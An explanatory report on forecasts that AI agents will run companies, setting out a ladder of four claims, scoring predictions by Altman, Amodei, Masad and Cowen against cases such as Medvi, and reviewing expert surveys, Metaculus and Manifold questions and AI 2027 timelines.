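# Predicting when AI will run companies: the forecasts, the evidence and how to judge them

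## What is predicted, and what would count as it happening

Some technology executives and forecasters expect that within a few years AI agents will do most of the operational work in companies, while a handful of people direct them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email, program code or a payment card. Operational work is the work that recurs week after week, such as selling, buying, producing, supporting customers, bookkeeping and hiring. It does not include setting the company's aims or being accountable for what the company does.

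The claims vary in how far they go. In March 2025 Amos Bar-Joseph, chief executive of the startup Swan AI, announced that its three founders would aim for $30 million in annual recurring revenue (income from subscriptions that renew) without hiring anyone else. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) recounts that more than twenty agents would replace departments. The security specialist Daniel Miessler goes further and puts the ideal number of human employees in any company at zero, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero*. Bar-Joseph set a measurable goal that leaves three people in charge, while Miessler's remark is about what owners would prefer and is not a forecast. Both can be mistaken for the claim that AI will soon run companies, though one could come true and the other fail.

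### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent plans a step, takes it, checks the result and adjusts the plan, repeating this loop until it has finished or needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with its Claude model filing receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, and chooses a category. It then submits the claim through the company's expense system, which a chatbot could not do. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, Claude may ask whether it should look up the expense policy, then continue with what it learns.

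Nobody has settled the definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" emphasizes the finished task, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model's control over its own steps. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, has a stricter test. A language model must keep its state from one session to the next, make plans of several steps, use outside tools and act without approval for each step. Older automation fails that test, as it should when judging forecasts about AI running companies. A shop's stock software may have reordered goods for twenty years when they ran low, and counting it as an agent would mean that AI has been running companies for a long time.

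A model becomes an agent through its scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and procedures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffold" in nearly the same sense. Anthropic divides the scaffold into a harness (instructions and guardrails), tools, and the environment the agent runs in. For instance, a harness might make the agent flag any expense above $100.

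The scaffold matters for forecasts because the same model can look like a different system when its scaffold changes. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) makes this point about research tasks. An agent given an open instruction has to find a method, but one given a detailed script only has to carry it out. Similarly, if people at a company have spent months writing procedures into the scaffold, they have already made some of the decisions that an observer might credit to the agent.

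### Four parts of a company's work

Forty people work at an imaginary online retailer of garden furniture. Two own and run it, six buy stock and do the marketing, ten answer customers, two keep the books and twenty work in the warehouse.

The owners set the aims a few times a year. They choose what to sell and to whom, whether to grow or take profits, and what the firm will refuse to do. Deciding means choosing within those aims, such as how many teak benches to order for spring, or whether to cut the price of parasols, change courier or hire a particular applicant. Staff at every level make decisions, down to the customer service worker who grants a $30 refund. Carrying out takes up most of the hours, and includes placing the order, writing the advertisement, replying to the customer, entering the invoice and packing the table. The owners also answer for the result. They sign the accounts,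 put in more money when cash runs short and deal with the lawsuit if a bench collapses.

Operational work includes both making decisions and carrying them out. The line between setting aims and making operational decisions is unclear, because aims can be more or less specific. "Make a profit" leaves almost every decision to whoever runs the shop, while "sell teak benches under $900 to homeowners in New England" leaves far fewer. An owner who revises the aims every week is in effect making operational decisions.

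A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), draws this line. It would create a kind of company whose "manager" is an AI agent that acts on "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The agent would make and carry out decisions, but the company's one owner, the "member", would still set its aims and answer for it. The owner would have to file a statement of the company's purpose and, as Fortune (2026) explains, keep it adequately capitalized.

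### A ladder of four claims

Forecasts about AI-run companies mix up at least four claims. For each claim, an outsider with access to the firm's records should be able to check a specific sign that it has come true.

| Claim | At the furniture retailer | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents assist most staff | All 40 people stay; agents draft replies, advertisements and purchase orders | Most staff hand agents multi-step tasks every week, and a person still sends or approves the result |
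| 2. Agents do most operational work under a lean team | A few people set direction and check results | Most refunds, orders and ledger entries go from start to finish with no person touching them |
| 3. No human makes decisions | The owners collect the profits; people may still pack tables | A full year of logs in which nobody approved, changed or reversed a decision |
| 4. No human is needed even in law | No owner, director or representative is a person | A registry accepts such a company, and a court enforces a contract against it |

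A firm at the second step is a lean-team company, and one at the third is a zero-person company.

A firm moves from assistance to a lean team when agents, rather than people, complete its transactions. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) grades agents on a scale that runs from observing to drafting, preparing actions for approval, executing low-risk actions within a budget and finally executing high-impact ones. If agents only draft and prepare, a person has to complete every transaction, and the firm is still at the first step however much time it saves. In 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told his staff to ask whether AI could do a job before opening a new position. A company can follow that rule for years while its agents only assist.

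*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes the same scale by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A lean team would have to act mostly as observers, because approval takes time. The span of supervision, meaning the number of agents whose work one person can check to an acceptable standard, can be small. Viktor Farcic, a software engineer who co-hosts the podcast behind DevOps Paradox's *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans* (2026), estimates that he can review about five new software features a night, at roughly an hour each. Agents could produce far more overnight, but reviewing a hundred a day would take nineteen more people. This is one person's estimate for one kind of work, but the same arithmetic applies to other kinds. If agents at the furniture retailer handled 4,000 messages and ledger entries a week and a person spent three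 minutes checking each, the checking would take 200 hours a week, or five full-time jobs. A lean team therefore has to check only samples and exceptions and accept that some errors will get through.

The next boundary, between a company with no employees and one with no people making decisions, is blurred more often. ComplexDiscovery describes the "zero-person startup" as a company without full-time employees or traditional executives, often with little or no human oversight. Three founders with no staff meet the condition about employees but may still make decisions all day. Farcic calls it cheating to count a company where a founder still works, because that is a one-human company. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that the startup Skyfall AI plans to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and let its AI oversee pricing, marketing, customer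 support, finance and operations while people gradually withdraw. The business could eventually become a zero-person company, but only once people had stopped overruling the AI. If they kept the power to overrule it but never used it, the case would be borderline, and a forecaster should decide beforehand whether to count it.

The fourth claim is about law, which need not change in step with the technology. A legislature could permit companies without people before any agent can manage one, or agents could make every decision in a firm whose human owner signs one form a year. Neither of two much-discussed proposals would allow a company without people. Under Delaware's draft, the member may be a company, but the representative who acts for the member must be a living human. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill as of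 mid-November 2026. Argentina's government has sent its congress a bill that makes human shareholders optional. Even the most autonomous form of company in that bill needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*.

A limited liability company may also meet the letter of the fourth claim, though perhaps not for long, by continuing to exist after it loses its last member. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that a uniform act allows this for 90 days, and that one state's statute allows it for 180 days or whatever other period the company's operating agreement sets.

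### How the count changes the answer

Headcount alone is an unreliable measure of how lean a company is, because it can fall without any AI. If the furniture retailer replaces its ten customer service workers with ten freelancers, its payroll drops from 40 to 30. If it hands the warehouse to a logistics firm, its payroll drops by another twenty, though the same people may still be packing the same tables in the same building. Counting everyone who contributes would include too many people, since the retailer always depended on couriers and furniture factories. A workable rule is to count the work that similar firms ordinarily do themselves, no matter who employs the people doing it.

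A zero-person company, in the sense used here, may still have people doing physical tasks for it. The retailer could therefore employ twenty packers who take every instruction from an agent and still qualify as "zero-person". Many readers would find that absurd, so forecasters who mean "no employees" should use those words.

Company size can also mislead. Technology executives often predict a one-person billion-dollar company, but the billion usually refers to valuation. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026), for example, describes the "one-person unicorn" as a company valued at $1 billion. Investors who pay $10 million for one percent of a startup value it at $1 billion, even if no customer has paid it anything yet. Swan AI's target is a harder test of whether agents are doing a company's work because it is set in revenue, which requires customers to buy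 something.

Then there is the word "most". Suppose agents take over all of the retailer's customer service and bookkeeping and nothing else. Each week that comes to 4,000 messages and ledger entries, against 2,500 orders that people pack and 100 purchasing and marketing jobs. The buyers and marketers earn $90,000 a year and everyone else below the owners earns $40,000. The agents' share of operational work, measured against what the work took before they arrived, comes out like this:

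| Measure | Warehouse in-house | Warehouse outsourced and left out of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 61% | 98% |
| Hours of work | 32% | 67% |
| Wage cost | 26% | 47% |

In the first column, the retailer passes when measured by tasks but fails when measured by hours. After outsourcing, it also passes by hours, though the agents do the same work as before. It fails by wage cost both before and after outsourcing, because the six buyers and marketers still make the expensive judgements.

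The phrase "before they arrived" matters because, measured by current spending, cheap agents would always seem to do a tiny share of the work, and the cheaper they became, the smaller that share would look. An existing firm has old payroll records to measure against, but an AI-native company, built around AI from the start, has none. A forecaster would have to use the staffing of a comparable ordinary firm and argue about which firm is comparable.

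### Three different dates

Each of the four claims can refer to the date when something becomes technically possible, when the first company does it, or when it becomes common. "AI will run companies by 2030" could therefore mean any of twelve things.

Technical possibility means that some agent, in some scaffold, could do the work at an acceptable error rate and cost if people let it. People decide separately whether to let it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework from inside a large enterprise, grades what an agent can do separately from what it may do, and the capability grade informs the permission grade but doesn't determine it. The furniture retailer might have an agent able to place the whole spring order and still limit it to $5,000, because one bad order could bankrupt the firm.

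The date of the first company is a poor guide to the other two dates because a first case needs only one founder willing to take the risk, and luck helps. If an agent-run shop had a 1% chance of surviving its first year, a thousand attempts would produce about ten survivors, and newspapers would write about those ten. A first case can therefore appear well before agents are dependable enough for an ordinary owner. It can also come late if the law forbids the arrangement or nobody with money wants to try it.

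Common use depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms after it has become technically possible. Owners have to hear of it, trust it, rebuild their procedures around it and decide what to do about their existing staff. "Common" also needs a threshold and a unit. If the unit is the number of companies, very small businesses could be enough to reach the threshold. A self-employed gardener whose agent handles bookings and invoices has a lean company of sorts, but already had a one-person company before using the agent. If the unit is sales or employment, the result depends on large firms. To be scored, a forecast needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for judging whether it came true, and these have to include the unit.

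## Predictions by technology executives and how they have turned out so far

Few executives attach resolution criteria to a prediction, so anyone who wants to score one has to start from the exact words. The best-known statements about AI-run companies come from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Amjad Masad of Replit, which sells an agent that builds software from written instructions. The economist Tyler Cowen made another in a conversation with Altman, who agreed with it. On the ladder of four claims, the statements sit like this:

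| Speaker and date | Exact words | Deadline | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, by February 2024 | "the first year that there is a one-person billion-dollar company" | None stated | 2, first company |
| Amodei, May 2025 | "2026", when asked about a "billion dollar company with one human employee" | End of 2026 | 2, first company |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Some small single-digit number of years", when asked how soon AIs will run 85% of an OpenAI division | Roughly 2027 to 2029 | 2, in one division |
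| Altman, October 2025 | An AI chief executive better than he is "clearly will happen someday" | None stated | Close to 3 |
| Cowen, October 2025 | "billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AIs" | About April 2028 | 2, first companies |
| Masad, October 2026 | "every company in the Fortune 500 will be a Self-Driving Company" | End of 2030 | 1 or 2, common use |

Putting the one-person company on the second step is generous. The wording of the first two predictions allows for a lone founder who reaches a billion dollars by paying other firms to do most of the work, with agents doing only a small part of it.

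### A bet without terms

Altman made his remark in an interview with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. He said such a company "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen," and that he and other technology chief executives had a betting pool in their group chat on the year it would appear. The remark is usually dated to early 2024, when *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) reported it, but Confino places the interview at a September conference, so Altman may have said it in 2023. Confino also interprets the bet as being about the company's valuation and a founder who has hired nobody. Altman specified neither in the words quoted, and he did not reveal which year he had picked.

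Dan Sutera, co-founder of the website design startup Muse, expected at the time that some founders would claim the title on a technicality by using contractors, who don't count as employees. He told Confino he would put an asterisk next to such a record. In 2008 the dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit with one employee, its founder Markus Frind. One person could run a very profitable internet business long before language models existed, so a tiny payroll is weak evidence that agents are doing the work.

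At Anthropic's first developer conference in May 2025, the company's product chief, Mike Krieger, asked Amodei when to expect the first billion-dollar company with one human employee. Amodei replied with only the year, according to the machine transcript in Sozai's *Code with Claude Opening Keynote*. traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, an annotated account of his return to the conference a year later, reports that he had put the chance at 70% to 80%. He didn't give that figure in the exchange with Krieger, though he may have given it on another occasion. The figure would change his score if the forecast failed. Under a common rule that squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, the penalty for a failed forecast is 1 point if it was made with certainty and 0.56 if it was made at 75%.

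InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) reports that on May 6, 2026 Amodei repeated the prediction and said that two-person companies built with AI had already passed $1 billion in valuation. According to traeai, he also mentioned solo founders whose companies were valued in the hundreds of millions, but did not name the two-person startup he had in mind. Eastern Eye quotes him as saying, "We're actually on track to achieve it." So in May 2026 Amodei still thought the one-person company was yet to come, although Altman had already accepted a company as the winner.

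### Medvi, and who counts

That company was Medvi, an online seller of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. Erin Griffith profiled it in the New York Times on April 2, 2026, and Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman’s prediction has come through* (2026) quotes the main facts. The founder, Matthew Gallagher, used AI to write the company's software and website copy, make its advertisements, handle customer service and analyze its performance. He outsourced what he could not do himself. Medvi gained 300 customers in its first month and 1,000 more in its second. Its sales were $401 million in 2025, its first full year. Gallagher then hired his younger brother Elliot, his only employee. In April, the company was on course for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026.

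Medvi's figures would be extraordinary even if they were heavily overstated. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* compares Medvi with its listed competitor Hims & Hers, which took in $2.4 billion in a year with 2,442 employees, or about $980,000 per employee. Medvi's 2025 sales come to $200 million for each brother, roughly two hundred times as much.

AI alone cannot explain a gap that large. Selling prescription drugs requires clinicians to prescribe them and pharmacies to dispense them, and a company with two employees has to buy that work from others. Medvi's headcount would be far above two if it included the people who do this work, though nobody can calculate the total without its suppliers' staffing figures.

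At Medvi, AI seems to have taken over several jobs that used to need departments, but Gallagher had to step in whenever it failed. Once, while he was hiking, a routine code update broke the checkout and he lost 200 customers. The AI also made expensive pricing mistakes. Gallagher was still running the business, so Medvi was well short of being a zero-person company.

It is also unclear whether Medvi is worth $1 billion. The $1.8 billion in the headlines is a projection of its 2026 sales, made about three months into the year, not a valuation based on what investors had paid for shares. PYMNTS puts Medvi's profit margin at nearly three times the 5.5% of Hims & Hers, or about 16%, which implies a profit of some $65 million in 2025. A $1 billion valuation would be around 15 times that profit, but only a little over three times the 2026 profit if the sales projection and the margin both held.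 That valuation is plausible, but much depends on whether Medvi's sales last.

Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* objects that Medvi's advertisements were full of fake doctors and patients, apparently generated by AI. The Times had described some of this as "shortcuts" that the company had fixed the year before, but Techdirt maintains that the company had not fixed them. It also complains that Altman's endorsement helped to sell the story. *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*, from the research firm Forrester, calls the Times article "fawning" and notes that Gallagher posted the next day that he had been "quietly building the fastest-growing company in history."

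None of the predictions requires a company to trade honestly, so fake doctors would not disqualify Medvi. But if deceptive advertising brought in a large part of its sales, the case is mainly evidence that AI has made advertising very cheap to produce, and much weaker evidence that agents can run a company well. A buyer valuing Medvi would also have to allow for refunds, lawsuits and action by regulators.

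Whether the prediction has come true by December 2026 depends on which version of it is being scored. On Medvi's record as reported in the spring, the results are:

| Criterion | Medvi |
|---|---|
| A founder who has hired nobody reaches a $1 billion valuation (Confino's reading of Altman) | Fails, because Gallagher hired his brother |
| A company with "one human employee" is worth $1 billion (Krieger's question to Amodei) | Passes on headcount only if the founder is not an employee; value unproven |
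| Two or three people run a company with $1 billion in annual sales (one reading of Cowen) | On course in April; the year's accounts will decide |
| The same, counting outsourced work that similar firms do themselves | Fails |
| Agents do most of the operational work | Unproven, and doubtful once outsourced work counts |

The wording in the second row can be read in two ways. Krieger almost certainly meant a company with one person in it, but read literally, his question fits a company with an owner and one employee, such as Medvi. Amodei doesn't seem to have read it literally, since he was still waiting for a one-person company in May.

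Cowen was less strict. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that Altman may have said one person, but "if the two are closely genetically related still I will count this." The reason was a joke, but he did count the company. By that standard, his own forecast was too cautious. He had expected companies of two or three people to take until about April 2028, and he accepted one after less than six months.

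### Divisions, chief executives and self-driving companies

Cowen had made that forecast on stage in October 2025, in the interview published as Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Most of the conversation on this subject was about OpenAI itself. Cowen asked how long it would be before AIs ran 85% of one of its divisions, excluding any tiny or insignificant one. Neither he nor Altman defined what the 85% would measure. As with the furniture retailer, the division could pass or fail depending on whether a scorer counts tasks, hours or wages.

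Altman went further than Cowen, saying he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO." When Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, such as the finance department, Altman said he meant all of it. He said he might still handle the public side of the job while the AI made the decisions. He called the idea a thought experiment for identifying the obstacles and gave no date.

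Altman's reply to Cowen's forecast about billion-dollar companies is more useful for judging timing. He agreed with the forecast and said AI would be able to do the work in less than two and a half years. He expected people to cause the delay, because they trust other people more than an AI even when they shouldn't. Earlier in the conversation he had given an example from his own company. He wanted agents to replace most office email and messaging by settling matters among themselves and calling on people when necessary. He said OpenAI was "very far" from having this internally, and he suspected this was because nobody there had tried.

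Masad's prediction, made on October 26, 2026, covers far more companies, the 500 largest in America by revenue. In *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, Masad (2026) describes a self-driving company as one where people define the goals, exercise judgement and remain accountable, while agents carry out the work within limits on when to act and when to ask. This resembles a lean-team company, except that he sets no minimum share of the work for agents and no maximum number of people. A bank with 200,000 staff could qualify if agents did enough of its work.

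The word "every" makes the forecast either very bold or nearly empty, depending on how strictly qualifying is defined. Suppose that each of the 500 companies had a 99% chance of qualifying by the end of 2030, independently of the others. The chance that all of them did would be under 1%. In practice their chances would rise and fall together, which makes it more likely that all would qualify, but a single slow-moving company would still make the forecast wrong. The forecast becomes likely only if the definition is loose enough to include almost any company that uses agents widely, in which case it amounts to the first claim on the ladder.

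Masad already counts Replit as a self-driving company, so its figures indicate what he means by the term. They come from a July 2026 post that the host of The AI Daily Brief reads out in *The Self-Driving Company* (2026). Between early January and late June, the amount of code Replit's engineers contributed rose 5.8-fold. But the engineering team roughly doubled over that period, and among a constant group of engineers the increase was 2.9-fold. The smaller figure is the better measure of AI's effect, though it also includes the effect of anything else that changed in those six months.

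Lines of code measure volume, and Masad concedes in Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself* that more is not always better. The July post gives some evidence that quality has held up. Agents now help review code, and review times, the rate at which engineers reverse changes and the trend in incidents have all stayed flat. The number of completed projects also rose sharply. Replit reports saving 30% of the time people spend on review. If that means total hours fell by 30%, each line of code now gets about an eighth of the human review time it got in January. That would extend the span of supervision, at least for software, where tests catch many of the errors.

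People are still involved, though. Replit's engineers do look at the code, but only "when it's about to get deployed," Masad told Platformer. When somebody reports a bug, an agent can write the whole fix, but only as a pull request, a proposed change for someone to accept. In customer support, the post's headline figure is that the team closes the hardest tickets, which agents pass on to people, 60% faster. Work that a person still has to finish counts as assistance, the first claim on the ladder, though an advanced form of it.

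Replit does not plan to shrink either. Masad told Platformer he was 100% sure that companies "will get smaller, and they will do layoffs." But when the interviewer asked about Replit in three years' time, he expected it to have more employees, because it could move into so many new fields. Both predictions may turn out to be right. A company can become self-driving in his sense while adding employees, so headcount alone would not reveal the change.

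### Altman's revised timing

In a long interview with the podcaster David Senra, released in August 2026, Altman admitted that he had been wrong about how fast AI would change things. According to the headline of one Chinese write-up, 新浪网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he said that he had misjudged several things and that AI is not changing the world so quickly. A fuller account, InternetUA's *Сем Альтман про ШІ* (2026), explains that when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023, he expected established software companies to start losing market share at once. Instead, customers kept buying from the same suppliers and working in the same ways.

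The subject came up because Shopify's Tobi Lütke had predicted that people would remember 2026 as the year when a newcomer with products built on AI from scratch could take any traditional business away from its owners. Altman admires Lütke but rejected the timing. He compared the situation to that of the video rental chain Blockbuster, whose customers kept driving to its shops when Netflix was already posting discs to people's homes. Blockbuster did not announce its bankruptcy until 2010.

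Altman also offered himself as an example. He has an agent that could deal with his email, but he still scrolls through the messages by hand, looking for the least unpleasant one to answer. He runs an AI company, has every reason to change this habit and needs no one's permission, so there is little reason to expect a purchasing department to change faster. Altman also welcomed the delay because it gives society more time to adapt.

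Altman has revised his view of how fast businesses change, but he has not become more doubtful about the technology. "We are on the eve of the singularity," he said on the podcast of the investment firm a16z in December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology advances too fast for past experience to be a guide. He was talking about mathematics and invention, and expected the next generation of models to help design things such as chips and perhaps space elevators. Habit could still slow companies' use of those models.

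### What the speakers sell and what they see

All three chief executives sell what they are predicting. Masad made his forecast in the announcement of a new product, Replit for Business, and he told Platformer that the self-driving company is "where the future lies for Replit." Amodei named 2026 to an audience of developers, many of whom pay for Anthropic's models. When Krieger then asked what advice he had for them, Amodei told them to be ambitious and to build things that did not quite work yet, because a better model would arrive within months. The predictions may still be sincere, but an early date helps the speaker's business today, and missing it does little harm years later.

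On the other hand, the heads of AI laboratories see models before anyone else does. 凤凰网 reports that, in late November and early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption. An outsider forecasting what AI could do in mathematics that month would have lacked the most important fact. The laboratories' reports on their own use of agents likewise give an early view of work that other companies may later hand over to agents.

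But seeing a model early reveals little about how customers will respond to it. Altman knew GPT-4 before the public did, yet he overestimated how quickly it would lead customers to leave their old suppliers. Amodei has erred in the other direction, underestimating how quickly customers would take up his own company's product. Anthropic planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but InfoQ reports that in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold. Over three months, that is the difference between growing by about 78% and tripling. Companies can buy a lot of AI without reorganizing themselves around it, so sales can grow quickly even when customers are slow to leave their old suppliers.

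It is reasonable to give these statements considerable weight on what agents will be able to do, especially within a year or so, and much less on when companies will reorganize around them. Statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Altman's admission about timing, deserve extra weight. Masad made another when he told Platformer that within three years people will use fewer apps because agents will simply solve the problem. He said this might sound detrimental to a business that helps people build apps.

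## What expert surveys and forecasting panels expect

In surveys and forecasting panels, many people answer the same question about timing, and most of them have no commercial interest in the answer. The wording, the sample and the spread of answers are usually published, so readers can check what a headline number refers to. But very few of the questions concern companies. Most are about when AI will match people at certain tasks or occupations, and it is harder than it seems to draw conclusions about a whole company from those answers.

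### Every task or every occupation

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others, chosen at random, estimated when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

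Taken literally, the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions told respondents to consider only what was feasible. The most likely explanation is that the two wordings made respondents think of different things. "Task" suggests something short with a clear end, such as translating a letter. The people asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, including a surgeon's, and it is easier to remember the awkward parts of a job when you picture the person doing it.

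Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so those dates are out of date, but there is no obvious reason for the wording effect to have disappeared. It should be at least as large for companies, which combine many occupations. Someone asked when an agent could answer the furniture retailer's customers, order its benches or enter its invoices might name an early date for each. The same person, asked when the shop could run for a year with nobody working there except its two owners, might think of a courier going bankrupt in December and name a much later date. A forecast about tasks therefore can't simply be reused as a forecast about firms, though neither answer is obviously better. The early dates leave out the work of fitting the tasks together, and the later date may reflect a problem that is easy to picture rather than hard to solve.

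### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly since mid-2025. The respondents in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public. The largest group of experts (97) worked at policy think tanks. The rest were computer scientists, economists and people from industry, in roughly equal numbers.

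The eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was the most relevant to who will do a company's office work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this if it happened.

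The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts put even odds on its arriving by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with even odds by 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' even-odds date moves to the late 2050s, and the chance by 2039 falls to about 20%. These adjusted figures are rough, because they combine the medians of two questions as if one person had given both.

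A lean-team company could arrive long before AGI in this sense. The furniture retailer only needs an agent that is dependable at customer service, bookkeeping and purchasing, not one that outperforms nine out of ten lawyers and architects. But a system could also meet the definition while failing at a tenth of the tasks in every job, and a company might still need people for those tasks.

LEAP's panelists expect large economic effects, but over decades. The tenth survey wave, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, asked about growth in 2050 under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year, compared with a recent average of about 2%. An economy doubles in 14 years at 5% growth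 and in 35 years at 2%. The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

### Questions that mention companies

Two public sites host questions that are more directly about firms. Metaculus collects and scores forecasts from anyone who signs up, while Manifold runs play-money markets. On Metaculus, the user will_aldred (2024) asked when a company that openly has an AI as its chief executive would first be worth more than $1 billion, and when one would first pass $1 trillion. In another Metaculus question, *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024), the AI starts with $100,000 and has a few months to make the money on a retail web platform.

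Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* is about the kind of one-person company the executives predicted. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* resolves on the highest automation rate achieved on a test made of freelance projects. The automation rate is the share of projects on which an AI's finished work is judged at least as good as a paid professional's.

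The last two rows of the table come from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026).

| Question | Median or probability | Spread | Forecasters | Date of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion company openly run by an AI chief executive | August 2050 | Not shown | 18 | November 2025 |
| The same, $1 trillion | June 2065 | Not shown | 18 | November 2025 |
| One-person billion-dollar company by 2040 | 37% | Not shown | A few dozen | April 2025 |
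| AI turns $100,000 into $1 million before 2030 | 17.8% | 8% to 61% | 58 | July 2025 |
| Best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, end of 2026 | About 30% | 26% chance of less than 20%; 22% chance of 50% or more | 20 | February 2026 |
| Fortune 500 companies with under 5,000 employees in 2030 | 46 | 35 to 56 (middle half) | 42 | December 5, 2026 |
| The same, in 2035 | 56 | 41 to 74 (middle half) | 59 | December 5, 2026 |

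Only the Fortune 500 forecasts are up to date. The others predate most of the models released in 2026, and some predate Medvi, the drug seller run by two brothers.

The dates for an AI chief executive are late compared with the same site's forecast for general AI. In June 2026, about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of February 2033 for the announcement of the first general AI system, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2029 to June 2041. That leaves 17 years between the first general AI and the first billion-dollar firm openly run by AI. Forecasters may expect owners, boards and legislatures to take that long. A company whose human chief executive signs whatever the AI recommends also wouldn't count, because the AI must run the firm "openly". But only 18 people answered the chief executive question, several months before the general AI forecast, and the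 gap may partly reflect who they were.

The Fortune 500 question has more forecasters, and anyone can check its result by counting companies. According to Metaculus' *How many Fortune 500 companies will have fewer than 5000 employees*, about 30 companies were below that threshold at the start. The median forecast for 2030 is 46, or about 16 more out of 500. Metaculus' commentary describes giants operating with workforces "once associated with small businesses", which is an odd description of a company with close to 5,000 employees. A company that got below 5,000 by outsourcing its warehouses would also count.

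These numbers did not rise during half a year of rapid AI progress. The Metaculus median for 2030 was 46 both on June 5, 2026 and in December, while the median for 2035 fell from 62 to 56. The number of people forecasting 2035 roughly doubled over that period, so newcomers may have lowered the median without anyone changing their mind.

Forecasters expect similarly modest changes in the number of people who run businesses. The median Metaculus forecast is that the number of general managers in the United States will fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035, with the middle half of the forecast running from an 18% fall to an 8% rise. For software developers the median is a 10% fall, and for total employment a 2% fall. If AI stopped improving on benchmarks, forecasters would expect total employment to rise by just under 1%, so they attribute a loss of roughly three percentage points to further progress.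 These forecasts are compatible with a few companies having hardly any staff, since those companies would barely change the national total.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and then advancing very quickly. The group regularly revises its forecasts. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

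The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the forecasts slightly and changed how the group makes them. The earlier model relied on time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

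In its simplest form, the new method assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If today's uplift is *u*, the uplift needed is *U* and the doubling time is *d* months, the wait is *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the uplift needed and 5 months for the doubling time. These give a wait of about 21 months, until spring 2028.

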